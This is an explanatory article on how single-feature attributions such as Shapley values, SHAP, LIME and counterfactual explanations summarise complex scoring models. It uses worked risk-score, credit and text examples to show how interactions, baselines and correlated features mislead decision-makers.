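# Single-Feature Explanations of Complex Models and How Decision-Makers Misread Them

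## What does it mean to explain a model's output by one feature?

A single-feature summary is a sentence or chart that names one input as the reason for a computer model's output. Examples include "The main reason for the high risk score was a missed court date" and a line in a letter that gives "length of residence" as the reason for refusing a loan. Courts, banks, hospitals and job centres use models whose outputs may come with a short explanation, and software can produce one even for a model that combines hundreds of inputs.

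### Models and the demand for explanations

A model is a rule that turns a description of a case into an output such as a score, a probability or a category. Each item in the description is a feature, such as a defendant's age, an applicant's income or whether a patient has a headache. Some models are small enough to print on a page. The Public Safety Assessment, used in some US courts, is a risk assessment instrument, a tool that scores a defendant's likelihood of rearrest or of missing court. It uses nine features: age, the pending charge and seven measures of the defendant's history with the criminal justice system. It gives these features whole-number weights and converts them into two scores from 1 to 6 (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022, *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*).

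Other models come from an algorithm that searches past data for patterns, and they can be far too large to read. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) mentions a model made of 1,000 decision trees, each ten questions deep, over 100 features. Each tree can have 1,024 end points, so the whole model can have about a million. Secrecy is another obstacle. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) points out that companies have an interest in withholding their algorithms, partly to protect trade secrets and partly to stop people from gaming the system.

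Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but they argue that people need a simpler stand-in for a complex one. The stand-in is usually a local explanation, which covers one output for one case, not the model's general behaviour.

People who have to act on a prediction want such explanations because they need grounds for accepting or rejecting it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts flu. A short list shows sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare that list with her medical knowledge. Explanations can also expose flaws in a model that its accuracy does not reveal. The same paper describes a classifier that sorted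 online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

Wachter and colleagues list three interests of the people a model scores: understanding the decision, contesting it, and learning what they could change to get a better result. European law now partly supports these interests. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, and that merely handing over the algorithm would not be concise and intelligible enough, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The ruling adds a legal reason to keep explanations short, besides the practical one.

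### Attributions and Shapley values

Most software for local explanations uses attributions. An attribution is a number that measures how much one feature contributed to one output, relative to a baseline. The baseline is the reference case or population to which the software compares the current case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common baselines, including an input of all zeros, the population average, and cases drawn from the model's training data.

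The choice of baseline can change the explanation even when the arithmetic is simple. US lenders that refuse credit must disclose their principal reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable ways to find them in a scoring system. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or of all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 20 points for income and 10 for length of residence. If the people who just passed average 25 and 18, residence is the bigger shortfall, at 8 points against 5. If all applicants average 40 and 22, income is the bigger shortfall, at 20 points against 12, so the lender could accurately name either factor as the main reason, depending on which average it used.

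The best-studied recipe for attributions comes from the theory of cooperative games, in which several players earn a sum together and the theorist wants to know what each player's part in it is worth. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, restates his answer of 1953: line the players up in random order and take the amount that each one adds, on average, on joining those already there. With features in place of players and the model's output in place of the winnings, this average is the feature's Shapley value:

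$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ (phi) is the attribution for feature $i$, $N$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, including the empty group. Vertical bars give the number of features in a set. $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. The square bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins $S$. An exclamation mark means factorial ($3! = 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6$, and $0! = 1$), and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The large sigma adds up the weighted changes over every group $S$.

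Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given way of filling in for absent features, they are also the only attributions of this additive form that meet three conditions: they sum to the output, they give nothing to an absent feature, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They called their version SHAP, which is also the name of the common software for computing Shapley values. The number of groups doubles with every added feature, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Approximations avoid this problem, and decision trees allow a faster exact method, which Lundberg and colleagues used to explain an output of the 1,000-tree model in 0.08 seconds.

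LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the case. Each feature's coefficient in the linear model is its attribution.

### An additive example

Suppose a risk score starts at 10, gains 5 points if the defendant is young, and gains 30 if the defendant has missed a court date before. A young defendant who has missed a court date scores 45. The baseline is a defendant with neither feature, who scores 10. That leaves 35 points to explain, and the two features can be introduced in only two orders.

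| Order of introduction | Added by youth | Added by the missed date |
|---|---|---|
| Youth, then missed date | 15 − 10 = 5 | 45 − 15 = 30 |
| Missed date, then youth | 45 − 40 = 5 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 30 |

The order makes no difference because the model is additive, meaning its output is a sum of separate effects, one per feature, with no interactions (parts of the output that depend on features jointly). "The missed date was the main reason" is true of this defendant and of everyone else who has missed a date. An older defendant with a missed date scores 40, with attributions of 0 for age and 30 for the missed date. Someone who has never missed a date gets an attribution of 0 for that feature, although it has the largest weight in the rule, so a local explanation can look very different from a description of the whole model.

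Changing the baseline changes the attributions. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If 40% of defendants are young and 20% have missed a date, the average score is 18, and the young defendant's attributions become 3 for youth and 24 for the missed date. Youth would have the larger attribution only in an unusual population where more than 90% of defendants had missed a date.

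### From the model to a sentence

Three reductions lie between a model and a sentence that names one feature.

Attribution software replaces the model with one number per feature. In the example this loses no information, since the numbers 10, 5 and 30 are enough to calculate any defendant's score. A model with interactions is harder to describe with separate numbers, so the software has to divide each joint effect among the features involved.

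The next step is to keep only the largest contributions. Ribeiro and colleagues justify this by arguing that nobody can take in hundreds or thousands of them, and LIME limits the number of features in an explanation. The standard SHAP chart for a single case, a "waterfall", starts at the average output and adds one contribution per row. It has ten rows by default, and the software merges the smallest contributions into a single row, according to the documentation page for SHAP's *waterfall plot*. The US credit commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

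The designer of an explanation chooses which features it shows. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes a field experiment at a European public employment service in which counsellors saw a model's estimate of each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment. Some counsellors also saw six features selected using SHAP. A "high" estimate came with the six features that raised it most, a "low" one with the six that lowered it most, and a "medium" one with three of each. A counsellor shown the features behind a "high" estimate therefore saw none that lowered it, however strong their effect.

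The last step is to put the chart into words. The sentence "the main reason was a missed court date" keeps the name of the feature but drops the 30 points, the 5 points for youth and the baseline. The same sentence would fit equally well if the missed date had added 18 points and youth 17. Credit notices can contain even less detail. Under the US commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" rather than say that the residence was too short. Language models increasingly write these explanations. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, a study of software that classifies heartbeats, twelve cardiologists rated written reports from a system that combined SHAP with a language model. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* summarises a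 study of skin disease diagnosis in which some users received a language model's plain-language account of the prediction.

### Counterfactual explanations

A one-feature explanation can also be given without attributions, as a counterfactual explanation, which states what changes to the inputs would have produced a different output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 but would have been accepted with £45,000. They say the explanation should ideally describe the smallest change that produces the other result, although they think several different counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one. The method requires running the model on altered inputs but not access to its inner workings. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice thought such information could be an appropriate way to make a credit decision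 intelligible.

A counterfactual may change several features at once or only one. Yacoby and colleagues used the single-change version in their study of judges. For each defendant, they went through the possible combinations of the nine risk factors and kept those that differed from the defendant's actual values in only one factor and led to a different recommendation.

An attribution measures how much a feature added to the score, whereas a single-change counterfactual identifies one change that would alter the label. In the additive example, suppose that a court labels scores of 35 and above "high". The young defendant with 45 points would drop to 15 without the missed date but only to 40 without the points for youth, so taking away the missed date is the one change that removes the label. If the threshold were 42, either change would be enough. "Had you been older, your score would not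 have been high" would then be a correct explanation, although youth added only 5 points and the missed date added 30. If the threshold were 12, neither change would be enough and no single-change counterfactual would exist. The attributions are 5 and 30 in all three cases because they divide up the score, which does not depend on the threshold.

### The readers

Many people who read these summaries make decisions about someone else. Yacoby and colleagues worked with eight sitting state court judges, who decide whether to release or detain a defendant before trial. Here, "judge" means a court judge, "decision-maker" means anyone else who decides with a model's help, and "LLM judge" means a language model used as an evaluator.

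Caseworkers are decision-makers of this kind. The employment experiment in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) covered 156 counsellors in six job centres, 79 of them in the centres with SHAP explanations. Every counsellor could replace the model's assessment with their own. Clinicians are another group, usually with little time per case. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular professionals, most participants found SHAP excellent for a quick first overview and often sufficient, and wanted counterfactuals available for predictions that seemed uncertain.

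Loan applicants know their circumstances better than the lender does, but they cannot run the model on altered inputs or look up how other people scored. The few reasons in the notice about their own case may be all they learn about how the model works.

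## How does an explanation by single features hide interactions?

In the additive example, a missed court date added 30 points to any defendant's score, so "the missed date was the main reason" left out little. The same sentence leaves out much more when features act together. Suppose a new rule starts at 10 points, adds 5 if the defendant is young, adds 5 if the defendant has missed a court date, and adds another 40 if both are true. Only four scores are possible:

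| | No missed date | Missed date |
|---|---|---|
| **Older** | 10 | 15 |
| **Young** | 15 | 60 |

The last 40 points are an interaction: no pair of separate effects for youth and the missed date can reproduce all four scores.

### Dividing a joint effect

A young defendant who has missed a court date scores 60, which is 50 points more than a defendant with neither feature. The split of those 50 points between the two features depends on the order in which they enter the calculation.

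| Order of introduction | Added by youth | Added by the missed date |
|---|---|---|
| Youth, then missed date | 15 − 10 = 5 | 60 − 15 = 45 |
| Missed date, then youth | 60 − 15 = 45 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 25 |

The 40 joint points go to whichever feature is added second. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets 20 of them plus its own 5, for a total of 25. The calculation is correct, but under this rule neither feature ever changes a score by 25 points. A missed court date adds 5 points for an older defendant and 45 for a young one.

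When a summary can name only one feature, a small change to the rule is enough to break the tie. If youth alone added 6 points instead of 5, the attributions would be 26 for youth and 25 for the missed date. The software would then name youth as the main reason and omit the missed date, without which the score would have been 16 instead of 61.

In models fitted to real data, the order in which features are introduced can change the direction of a feature's effect as well as its size. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on data about Titanic passengers. The model gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. When they explained this prediction by introducing his ticket class before his age, second class lowered the probability by 7 percentage points and his age raised it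 by 81. When they introduced age first, age raised it by 27 points and second class by another 48. SHAP gave second class an attribution of +24 points, which does not show that second class raised the boy's predicted chance of survival only in combination with his age.

### Three rules with the same attributions

Redundant features interact in the opposite way. A rule might give 60 points to anyone who is young or has missed a date, and 10 to everyone else. For someone with both features, the first to enter the calculation adds 50 points and the second adds nothing, so each again averages 25. An additive rule of 10 points plus 25 for each feature would give that person the same score and the same attributions.

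| Rule | Score with both features | Attributions | Score with only one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 60 | 25 and 25 | 35 |
| Joint | 60 | 25 and 25 | 15 |
| Redundant | 60 | 25 and 25 | 60 |

A reader who sees only this defendant's attributions can't tell which rule produced them. If the missed court date turns out to be a clerical error, correcting the record would lower the score by 25 points under the additive rule, 45 under the joint rule and 0 under the redundant rule. If the court labels scores of 40 and above "high", the correction would remove that label under the additive and joint rules but not under the redundant one.

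Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) discuss an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. A species of beetle grows longer wings at certain temperatures if it carries either of two mutations. Lipton holds that the temperature explains a beetle's long wings better than either mutation does, because the temperature was necessary and neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing the credit among the temperature and both mutations conflicts with this way of explaining. The ranking can still match Lipton's. For a beetle that carries both mutations, compared with a baseline that lacks all three conditions, the Shapley value gives two thirds of the credit to temperature and a sixth to each mutation. But a reader cannot tell from these numbers that the beetle would still have long wings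 if it lacked one of the mutations.

### Dependence on the baseline

Under the joint rule, youth and the missed court date get equal credit only because the baseline is a defendant with neither feature. A court could just as reasonably compare the defendant with other young people, other people who have missed a date, or the average defendant. The last row of the table uses the additive example's population (40% young, 20% with a missed date) and assumes the two features are independent.

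| Baseline | Baseline score | Youth | Missed date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, no missed date | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Young, no missed date | 15 | 0 | 45 |
| Older, missed date | 15 | 45 | 0 |
| Population average | 16.2 | 17.4 | 26.4 |

"The missed date added 45 points" is correct when the defendant is compared with young people who have not missed a court date. Youth gets 0 points because the defendant and the baseline share it. A reader who applies the figure to an older defendant will be badly wrong, since a missed date adds only 5 points for older people. "Youth added 45 points" is equally correct when the baseline is older people who have also missed a date. When the baseline is the population average, the missed date gets more points than youth because missed dates are rarer, even though the rule gives both features the same weight.

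Sarpong and Commey also show that attributions depend on the baseline, using the product of two features, $x_1 \cdot x_2$, when both equal 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets an attribution of ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. They regard both results as valid answers to different questions, but a reader who doesn't know the baseline can't tell which question was answered.

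The feature that ranks first can depend on which other features are recorded. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature changes the attributions when the software fills in absent features from cases that match the known ones. Suppose the file also records a warrant for non-appearance, which everyone who missed a date has and nobody else does. Measured against the population average, the attribution for youth rises from 17.4 to 20.6, while the missed date and the warrant get 11.6 each. The "main reason" changes from the missed date to youth, although nobody's score has changed.

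### Pairwise interaction values

Lundberg and colleagues extended SHAP so that it can report joint effects separately. For two features, the calculation takes the score with both, subtracts the score with each one alone, and adds back the baseline score:

$$60 - 15 - 15 + 10 = 40$$

If the model has other features, the software works out this difference with each possible group of them already present and takes a weighted average. The SHAP interaction value then assigns half of the result to each member of the pair, here 20 and 20. A feature's main effect is what remains of its Shapley value after subtracting its share of every interaction, here 25 − 20 = 5. The explanation becomes a small grid:

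| | Youth | Missed date |
|---|---|---|
| **Youth** | 5 | 20 |
| **Missed date** | 20 | 5 |

Each row adds up to its feature's Shapley value of 25, and the whole grid adds up to 50. With this baseline, the grid recovers the rule exactly, giving 5 points for each feature and 40 for the pair.

The same calculation distinguishes the three rules. For the additive rule, the interaction is 60 − 35 − 35 + 10 = 0, with main effects of 25 each. For the redundant rule, it is 60 − 60 − 60 + 10 = −50, with main effects of 50 each. A negative interaction means the features overlap, so together they add less than the sum of what each adds alone.

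Lundberg and colleagues applied the method to a model of mortality over 20 years, fitted to the health records of 9,932 people. People with the same systolic blood pressure received quite different attributions for it. Most of this variation came from an interaction with age, because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for the young than for the old. After the researchers removed the interactions, people with the same blood pressure had nearly the same main effect.

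Interaction values still depend on the baseline. If the baseline is young people without a missed date, the interaction in the joint rule is 0, because youth doesn't vary in that comparison, and all 45 points appear as a main effect of the missed date. If the baseline is the population average, the interaction is 19.2, with main effects of 7.8 for youth and 16.8 for the missed date. A reader who mistook these figures for the rule's weights would underestimate the joint effect by more than half. Interaction values also make explanations longer. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, and pairs don't capture interactions among three or more features, so designers have to choose among several competing indices and find a way to display the result.

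### The argument that Shapley values suit additive models

One formula covers all of these cases. It splits a model's output into parts, one for each group of features, where a group's part is whatever its members add jointly beyond the contributions of smaller groups. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, use it to write the Shapley value of feature $i$ as

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{f_S}{|S|}$$

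Here $f_S$ is the part that belongs to group $S$, $|S|$ is the number of features in the group, and the sum runs over every group that includes $i$. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features in it. Under the joint rule youth gets 5 + 40/2 = 25, and under the redundant rule it gets 50 − 50/2 = 25.

Kumar and colleagues criticize this equal division. They agree that Shapley values match intuition for an additive model with independent features, but they question the reason for choosing Shapley values at all. The classical proof that the Shapley value is unique relies on a condition called additivity, which requires the attributions for the sum of two models to equal the sum of the attributions for each. They note that a standard game theory textbook calls this condition "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. They find it reasonable when the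 models are themselves additive but see little reason for it otherwise.

Without the condition, the credit can be shared in other ways. A very crude one gives nothing to irrelevant features and divides the credit equally among the others. This would be useless for an additive model, since a feature worth 30 points would get the same as one worth 5. Kumar and colleagues show that Shapley values do this for a whole class of non-additive models. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, the expected output is zero until every feature is known, so each of $d$ features gets $1/d$ of the output whatever its own value. If the features are 100 and 0.1, the output is 10 and each gets 5. Yet adding 1 to the smaller feature raises the output by 100, while adding 1 to the larger raises it by 0.1.

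*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) gives an example where only part of the model is a product. The model is $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, the features are independent and average zero, and all three equal 1. The output is 3, and each feature gets an attribution of 1. Yet changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 2, while the same change to $x_1$ lowers it by 1. The paper's method searches for groups of features linked by interactions and gives each group a single attribution, here 1 for $x_1$ and 2 for the pair. For the joint rule, it would give one attribution of 50 to "young and missed a date". This is more accurate for small groups, but groups can become large. If A interacts with B and B with C, all three share one number, and in a model with many interactions a single group could include every feature.

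There is no obvious reason to split the 40 joint points unequally, since neither youth nor the missed date could have produced them without the other. People seem to share this intuition. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 online participants a decision tree in which having both a fever and a cough raised the risk of a disease from an average of 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 extra points between the symptoms. Most often, they split the points equally. This supports 30 and 30 as a fair way to share credit, but the participants could see the tree and so knew that the symptoms acted together. The study did not test whether someone shown only "fever 30, cough 30" would realise that a cough without a fever leaves the risk low.

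Much of the disagreement is about how people use the numbers. Kumar and colleagues judge attributions as a guide to what would happen if a feature changed. Shapley values split interactions equally between the features involved, which fails for that purpose when interactions are large but is still a correct way to divide up the difference from a baseline. Enouen and Liu proved a general version of the criticism, which is one of several impossibility theorems about attributions. They showed that Shapley values are enough to answer every question about how a class of models behaves only if no model in the class contains interactions.

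### How common interactions are

How much this matters depends on how often models rely on interactions. Gosiewska and Biecek tested this on 28 public data sets for yes-or-no classification. On each, they trained a random forest and three boosted tree models, which add up the outputs of many small trees. The boosted models differed in depth, the maximum number of splits in a row, where each split tests one feature. A tree of depth 1 uses only one feature, so a sum of such trees is additive. Depth 2 allows interactions between two features, and depth 3 allows them between three. They explained 50 predictions from each model, 5,600 in all, using their own method, which looks for interactions between pairs of features.

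Gosiewska and Biecek report that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their tables add up to 2,036 explanations with at least one interaction, or 36%.

| Model | Explanations with an interaction (of 1,400) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth 1 (additive) | 205 | 15% |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 466 | 33% |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 650 | 46% |
| Random forest | 715 | 51% |

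The first row tests the method on models built to have no interactions, and the method still reported 205. Four of the 28 data sets account for 192 of these. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute the detections to correlations between features in the data. The output scale is another possible cause. Boosted classifiers usually add up their effects in log-odds, and converting the total into a probability makes the effect of one feature depend on the others. An explanation of the probability would then contain real interactions even though the sum in log-odds has none.

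The method can also miss interactions. It ranks single features and pairs by the size of their effects and works down the list, using each feature once. A pair therefore appears in the explanation only if its joint effect is larger than the separate effect of either feature. Smaller interactions go unreported, even though they also make single-feature attributions less exact. Among explanations of non-additive models, 44% contained an interaction this large, but the share varied greatly between data sets. In one artificial logic puzzle, every explanation of the three non-additive models contained an interaction, and in another none did. In a data set on credit applicants, 13 to 17 of the 50 explanations did, depending on the model, or roughly three in ten.

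Differences in accuracy between models also provide evidence of interactions, without relying on any method of detecting them. Enouen and Liu trained an additive model and an unrestricted one on the same data and compared their accuracy.

| Task | Additive model | Unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly demand for shared bicycles (error) | 17.4% | 6.6% |
| Type of tree cover on a plot of land (accuracy) | 72.4% | 80.4% |
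| Bird species in a photograph (accuracy) | 33.2% | 65.0% |

In the bicycle data, the hour interacts with whether it is a working day, because people travel at different times at weekends. In the tree data, altitude and soil type are partly redundant, because some soils occur only at low altitudes and others only at high ones. For both tasks, a model that allowed a few interactions among small groups of features slightly outperformed the unrestricted one, so an explanation that included a few interactions could have covered what mattered. For the bird images, models that combined up to nine neighbouring patches reached only 46.8% accuracy. A gap in accuracy shows that interactions help with a task, but the lack of a gap is weaker evidence about any particular model, because the model may use interactions it does not need.

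### Words that matter jointly

The meaning of a sentence depends heavily on how its words combine. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", which a language model that sorts film reviews classifies as positive. Methods that score single words give positive attributions to both "never" and "fails", as if each word were favorable on its own. Hiding "never" makes the model classify the sentence as negative, because the remaining words are "Her acting fails to impress".

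*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measured interactions between pairs of words in two older language models, BERT and GPT-2. Words in the same fixed expression, such as "break a leg", often interacted more strongly than the average pair of words the same distance apart. This pattern was consistent in BERT, but in GPT-2 it appeared mainly when the words were further apart and further from the word the model was predicting.

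To find interactions in longer texts, SPEX hides many different sets of words, runs the model each time, and searches for a small number of word groups that together account for the changes in output. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a faster successor, *ProxySPEX*, to compare explanations with and without interactions. They measured how well each explanation predicted a model's output when a random selection of the input was hidden. Across four data sets of text and images, explanations with interactions were about 15 to 25% more faithful than the best explanations that used only separate effects. Those separate effects came from a regression, which is a stronger baseline than SHAP. In earlier tests, SHAP predicted the outputs less accurately than using their average as every prediction. However, models don't normally read reviews with half the words missing, so faithfulness on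 such inputs may differ from faithfulness on ordinary text.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a wrong answer. They altered the trolley problem so that the runaway trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever would only risk a muscle strain. They then asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, whether the statement "you should not pull the lever" was true or false. It wrongly chose "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most harmful attributions to the two occurrences of "trolley" and suggested that the final sentence helped the model towards the right answer. SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words, namely both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues think this combination reflects the wording of the original problem, and suggest that the model had learned that version too closely. Their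 diagnosis rests on a single prompt, but scores for separate words could hardly have led to it, since each of the four words fits the altered problem as well as the original.

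## How much can be inferred from an attribution score?

Suppose software explains a defendant's risk score and ranks a missed court date first. If it has computed the Shapley values correctly, the ranking shows only that the missed date moved this model's score further from the baseline than any other feature did, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. If the software also fills in absent features independently of the known ones, a feature that the model ignores always gets 0, so a non-zero attribution shows that the model uses the feature somewhere.

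Readers usually want to know something an attribution doesn't measure, such as whether the model's score would fall if the feature changed, whether they can disregard a feature with an attribution of 0, or whether the explanation would identify the same feature if the developers retrained the model. Interactions between features make the first question hard to answer from attributions. A single feature with a curved effect can also mislead readers about the direction of change, and correlated features can make the order of a ranking depend on chance.

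### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if it scores each feature of an additive model as though that feature's effect were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the output's sensitivity to a feature along a path from the baseline to the case.

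Together, the two properties leave no freedom when a model is additive. If feature $j$ contributes $g_j(x_j)$ to the output, its attribution must be

$$\phi_j=g_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)]$$

where the last term is the average contribution of that feature over the baseline. Suppose two lenders score income, among other things, and an applicant earns £30,000. Half of the people in the baseline earn £20,000 and half earn £60,000.

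| Income | Points from lender A | Points from lender B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 30 | 30 |
| £30,000 (the applicant) | 50 | 50 |
| £31,000 | 52 | 48 |
| £60,000 | 50 | 50 |

The baseline average is 40 points for both lenders, so income gets an attribution of +10 from each. Yet a £1,000 pay rise would help the applicant with lender A and hurt them with lender B. The attribution does not reflect this difference because the formula does not use the points for £31,000. A flexible model fitted to data can have dips like lender B's, even though nobody would write such a rule by hand. A baseline with many incomes, some of them near £31,000, would not solve the problem, because different points at distant incomes could bring the average back to 40.

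The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the case and any attribution score, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with both, because the model's outputs away from the case can be adjusted to give the required average. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the case and receive the same attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a limit on every test that uses only the attributions. Suppose someone wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. The test's sensitivity is its chance of recognising a rising model, and its specificity is its chance of recognising a falling one, each measured on the model for which the test does worst. The theorem states that

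$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

A coin flip scores ½ + ½ = 1, so no test of this kind is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same limit applies to tests of whether the output changes with the feature at all.

The theorem requires a feature that varies continuously, a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of the case, and a class of models that includes simple bent lines. Neural networks of ordinary size meet the last condition, but linear models do not, and their attributions do show how the output changes. The theorem therefore has little bearing on an instrument that only adds up points.

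Researchers draw the inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that used Shapley values near zero to identify eligibility criteria that had no effect on the survival results. The theorem shows that the Shapley values could not establish this conclusion, though it may still be true.

Attribution scores can mislead even for very simple models. For one family of one-feature curves, Bilodeau and colleagues report that the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of the models, meaning it is positive where the output is falling or negative where it is rising. That range is right for a baseline that averages zero, but other baselines can give much lower figures. For the curves $ax^2-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the sign is wrong for 31% of the curves if half the baseline is at −0.8 and half at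 0.8. If the whole baseline is at 0.8, close to the input being explained, the sign is wrong for about 2%.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues propose instead deciding on the question first and then running the model on inputs that answer it. One run with an income of £31,000 answers the loan applicant's question. When a missed court date turns out to be a clerical error, one run on the corrected record gives the new score, whatever interactions the model contains. Single-change counterfactual explanations also come from running the model on altered inputs.

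Some questions need more runs. To find out whether a model reacts to small changes in a feature, a tester can try $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$ of the actual one. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, the chance of missing a reaction of size $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, the bracket equals 0.6, and five runs detect the reaction more than 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows quickly when features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000. A developer can usually do that many, but a defendant or a loan applicant normally can't run the model even once.

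### Rankings of correlated features

Everything so far concerns one fixed model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask what happens when developers train a model again, and they consider three properties that people expect of a ranking of features:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a larger attribution.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
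- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair. (This is a different property from completeness in the sense of Bilodeau and colleagues.)

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can have all three when training can produce models that order two features in opposite ways. This can happen with the warrant for non-appearance from the previous section, which is an exact copy of the missed date. Training could produce a model that adds 30 points for the missed date and ignores the warrant, or one that does the reverse. Both models give every defendant the same score, so they are equally accurate. But if the software fills in absent features independently, the missed date gets all the credit in the first model and none in the second.

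A complete ranking has to put one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both models. Either order contradicts one model's attributions, so the ranking cannot be faithful to both models. This argument does not depend on SHAP or any other particular method.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. The check also exposed two contradictions in an early version of the assumptions behind their other results. The central theorem assumes only that opposite orderings occur. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from this assumption, but experiments are needed to show whether opposite orderings occur for a particular data set. Caraker and colleagues argue that they must occur when two correlated features play symmetrical roles in the data and training involves some randomness. Each order then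 comes up half the time.

The theorem limits what can be inferred from the top feature. It can be correct that a missed date contributed most to the score a particular model produced, but it doesn't follow that missed dates predict rearrest better than warrants do, since another equally accurate model would rank the warrant first. A lender that retrains its model every month could refuse two identical applicants in different months and give them different reasons, even if both versions of the model would have given them the same score.

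One option is to give up completeness. Caraker and colleagues train many models, average the attributions and report a tie between features that the average does not separate. In their example, a credit notice would name income and debt-to-income ratio jointly as the main risk factors. The result is more stable, but an average over 25 models does not exactly describe any of them, and a single model refused the applicant.

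### Irrelevant features with high scores

Another line of criticism uses logic to define which features matter. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) count a feature as relevant to a case if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. They prove that, for any number of features above two or three, there are yes-or-no functions for which Shapley values give misleading information about relevance.

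Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, present a very small example, with two features that can each be 0 or 1:

| | Second feature 0 | Second feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First feature 0** | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| **First feature 1** | 1 | 1 |

In the case to be explained, both features are 1 and the output is 1. The first feature guarantees this output by itself, so the second is irrelevant. The baseline treats all four combinations as equally likely, which gives an average output of 0.75.

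| Order of introduction | Added by the first feature | Added by the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Second, then first | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | 0.25 |

The Shapley value gives the only relevant feature a score of 0 and the irrelevant one all the credit. A reader who acted on the ranking would change the second feature and see no effect. The arithmetic is still correct, because learning only that the second feature is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25. The Shapley value averages over such states of partial knowledge, whereas relevance concerns a case whose feature values are all known.

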